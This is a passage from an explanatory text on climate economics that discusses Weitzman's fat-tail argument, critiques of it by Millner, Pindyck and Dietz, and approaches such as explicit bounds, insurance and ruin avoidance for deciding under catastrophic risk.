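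Catastrophes also change how many people there are. Weitzman and his critics implicitly judged the future by average wellbeing, so a disaster that killed most people but left the survivors as well off as before would count as no loss. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amounts by which each person's wellbeing exceeds a critical level, another number that someone has to choose. Because this sum depends on the number of people, it reduces the weight of the extreme tail, since a world with almost no consumption would also have few people to count.

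### Weitzman's reply

In his 2011 article, Weitzman called infinity a "side show" and said the real problem was that the results were not robust. Critics could remove the infinity by capping utility or cutting off the distribution, but the answer would then depend on the cap or cutoff they chose. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, by 2013, he called the infinite result "absurd" and presented the theorem as a cautionary tale.

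His best evidence concerns damage. DICE implies that 10 °C of warming would reduce output by 19%, while Pindyck's formula implies a loss of 91%. If the economy otherwise grew by 2% a year for two centuries, the DICE loss would be equivalent to growing by 1.9% a year instead. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 1.5 times as much as today under DICE's formula and 121 times as much under Pindyck's. Observations of past warming can't show which formula is right at 10 °C, and DICE's was never meant for such temperatures.

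Weitzman also answered those who thought a conclusion resting on a cut-off could not guide policy. He argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to his fat-tailed model and someone else's thin-tailed one should lean towards the fat-tailed model, because it involves far larger losses. Likewise, a homeowner with conflicting advice about fire insurance should not decide by tossing a coin. The argument is right about the direction of the response, but Weitzman admitted that the size was much less clear. The theorem also can't rank dangers, since it would give the same infinite value to any risk with unlimited losses. To argue that climate change was more worrying than asteroids, Weitzman compared their estimated probabilities.

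Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and damage into a full climate and economic model. The results depended strongly on the tail, but under plausible assumptions the discount rate could still matter. Because the tail did not override everything else, the findings fit Weitzman's later position better than his original theorem.

### Deciding without a reliable average

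One option is to set an explicit bound, λ, and publish the results for several values of it. The formula qλ/(1 + qλ) is convenient for this, where q is the probability of catastrophe. A 0.2% chance of a life-ending catastrophe would justify spending up to 17% of consumption with λ at 100, and 67% with λ at 1,000. Readers can then see how much of the recommendation comes from evidence about q and how much from a judgement about λ. The method works well when every reasonable bound leads to the same decision, and otherwise it still helps identify what people disagree about.

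Another approach is to treat prevention as insurance and ask how much of the tail each payment removes. Weitzman's 2011 figures allow this comparison for different greenhouse gas concentrations, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Concentration | Chance of 10 °C or more, Pareto | Chance of 10 °C or more, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 0.83% | about 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 700 ppm | 3.2% | 0.1% |
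| 900 ppm | 6.6% | 2.1% |

Holding concentrations at 700 ppm instead of 900 lowers the risk by 3.4 percentage points under the Pareto and 2 under the Gaussian, so someone who believes either curve has a similar reason to pay for it. Going from 700 to 500 lowers the risk by another 2.4 points under the Pareto but only 0.1 under the Gaussian, so whether this second step is worth paying for depends on the shape of the tail. Current estimates of sensitivity imply lower probabilities than these, but the pattern would be the same.

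Society also can't afford to insure fully against every possible catastrophe. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Together they would cost 120% of national income. Waiting to see how bad climate change becomes is cheaper but risky, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. In one study that Weitzman cites, if carbon dioxide peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, it would still be at about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after a thousand years. Weitzman therefore wanted research into emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, while warning that they could have dangerous side effects.

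A third approach is to avoid ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. In an average, a disaster counts as one bad result among many, but ruin also ends every later opportunity. A civilisation that accepts a 0.1% chance of ruin each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, however well it does in the meantime.

Taken literally, a ban on any risk of ruin would forbid nearly everything, including some remedies for climate change. A workable rule needs a limit on the probability of ruin, and whether a policy stays within that limit depends on the tail of the distribution. Suppose a government wants to keep the chance of 10 °C of warming below 1%. With Weitzman's Pareto curve, it must hold greenhouse gases to about 520 ppm, while with his Gaussian it can let them reach about 830 ppm.
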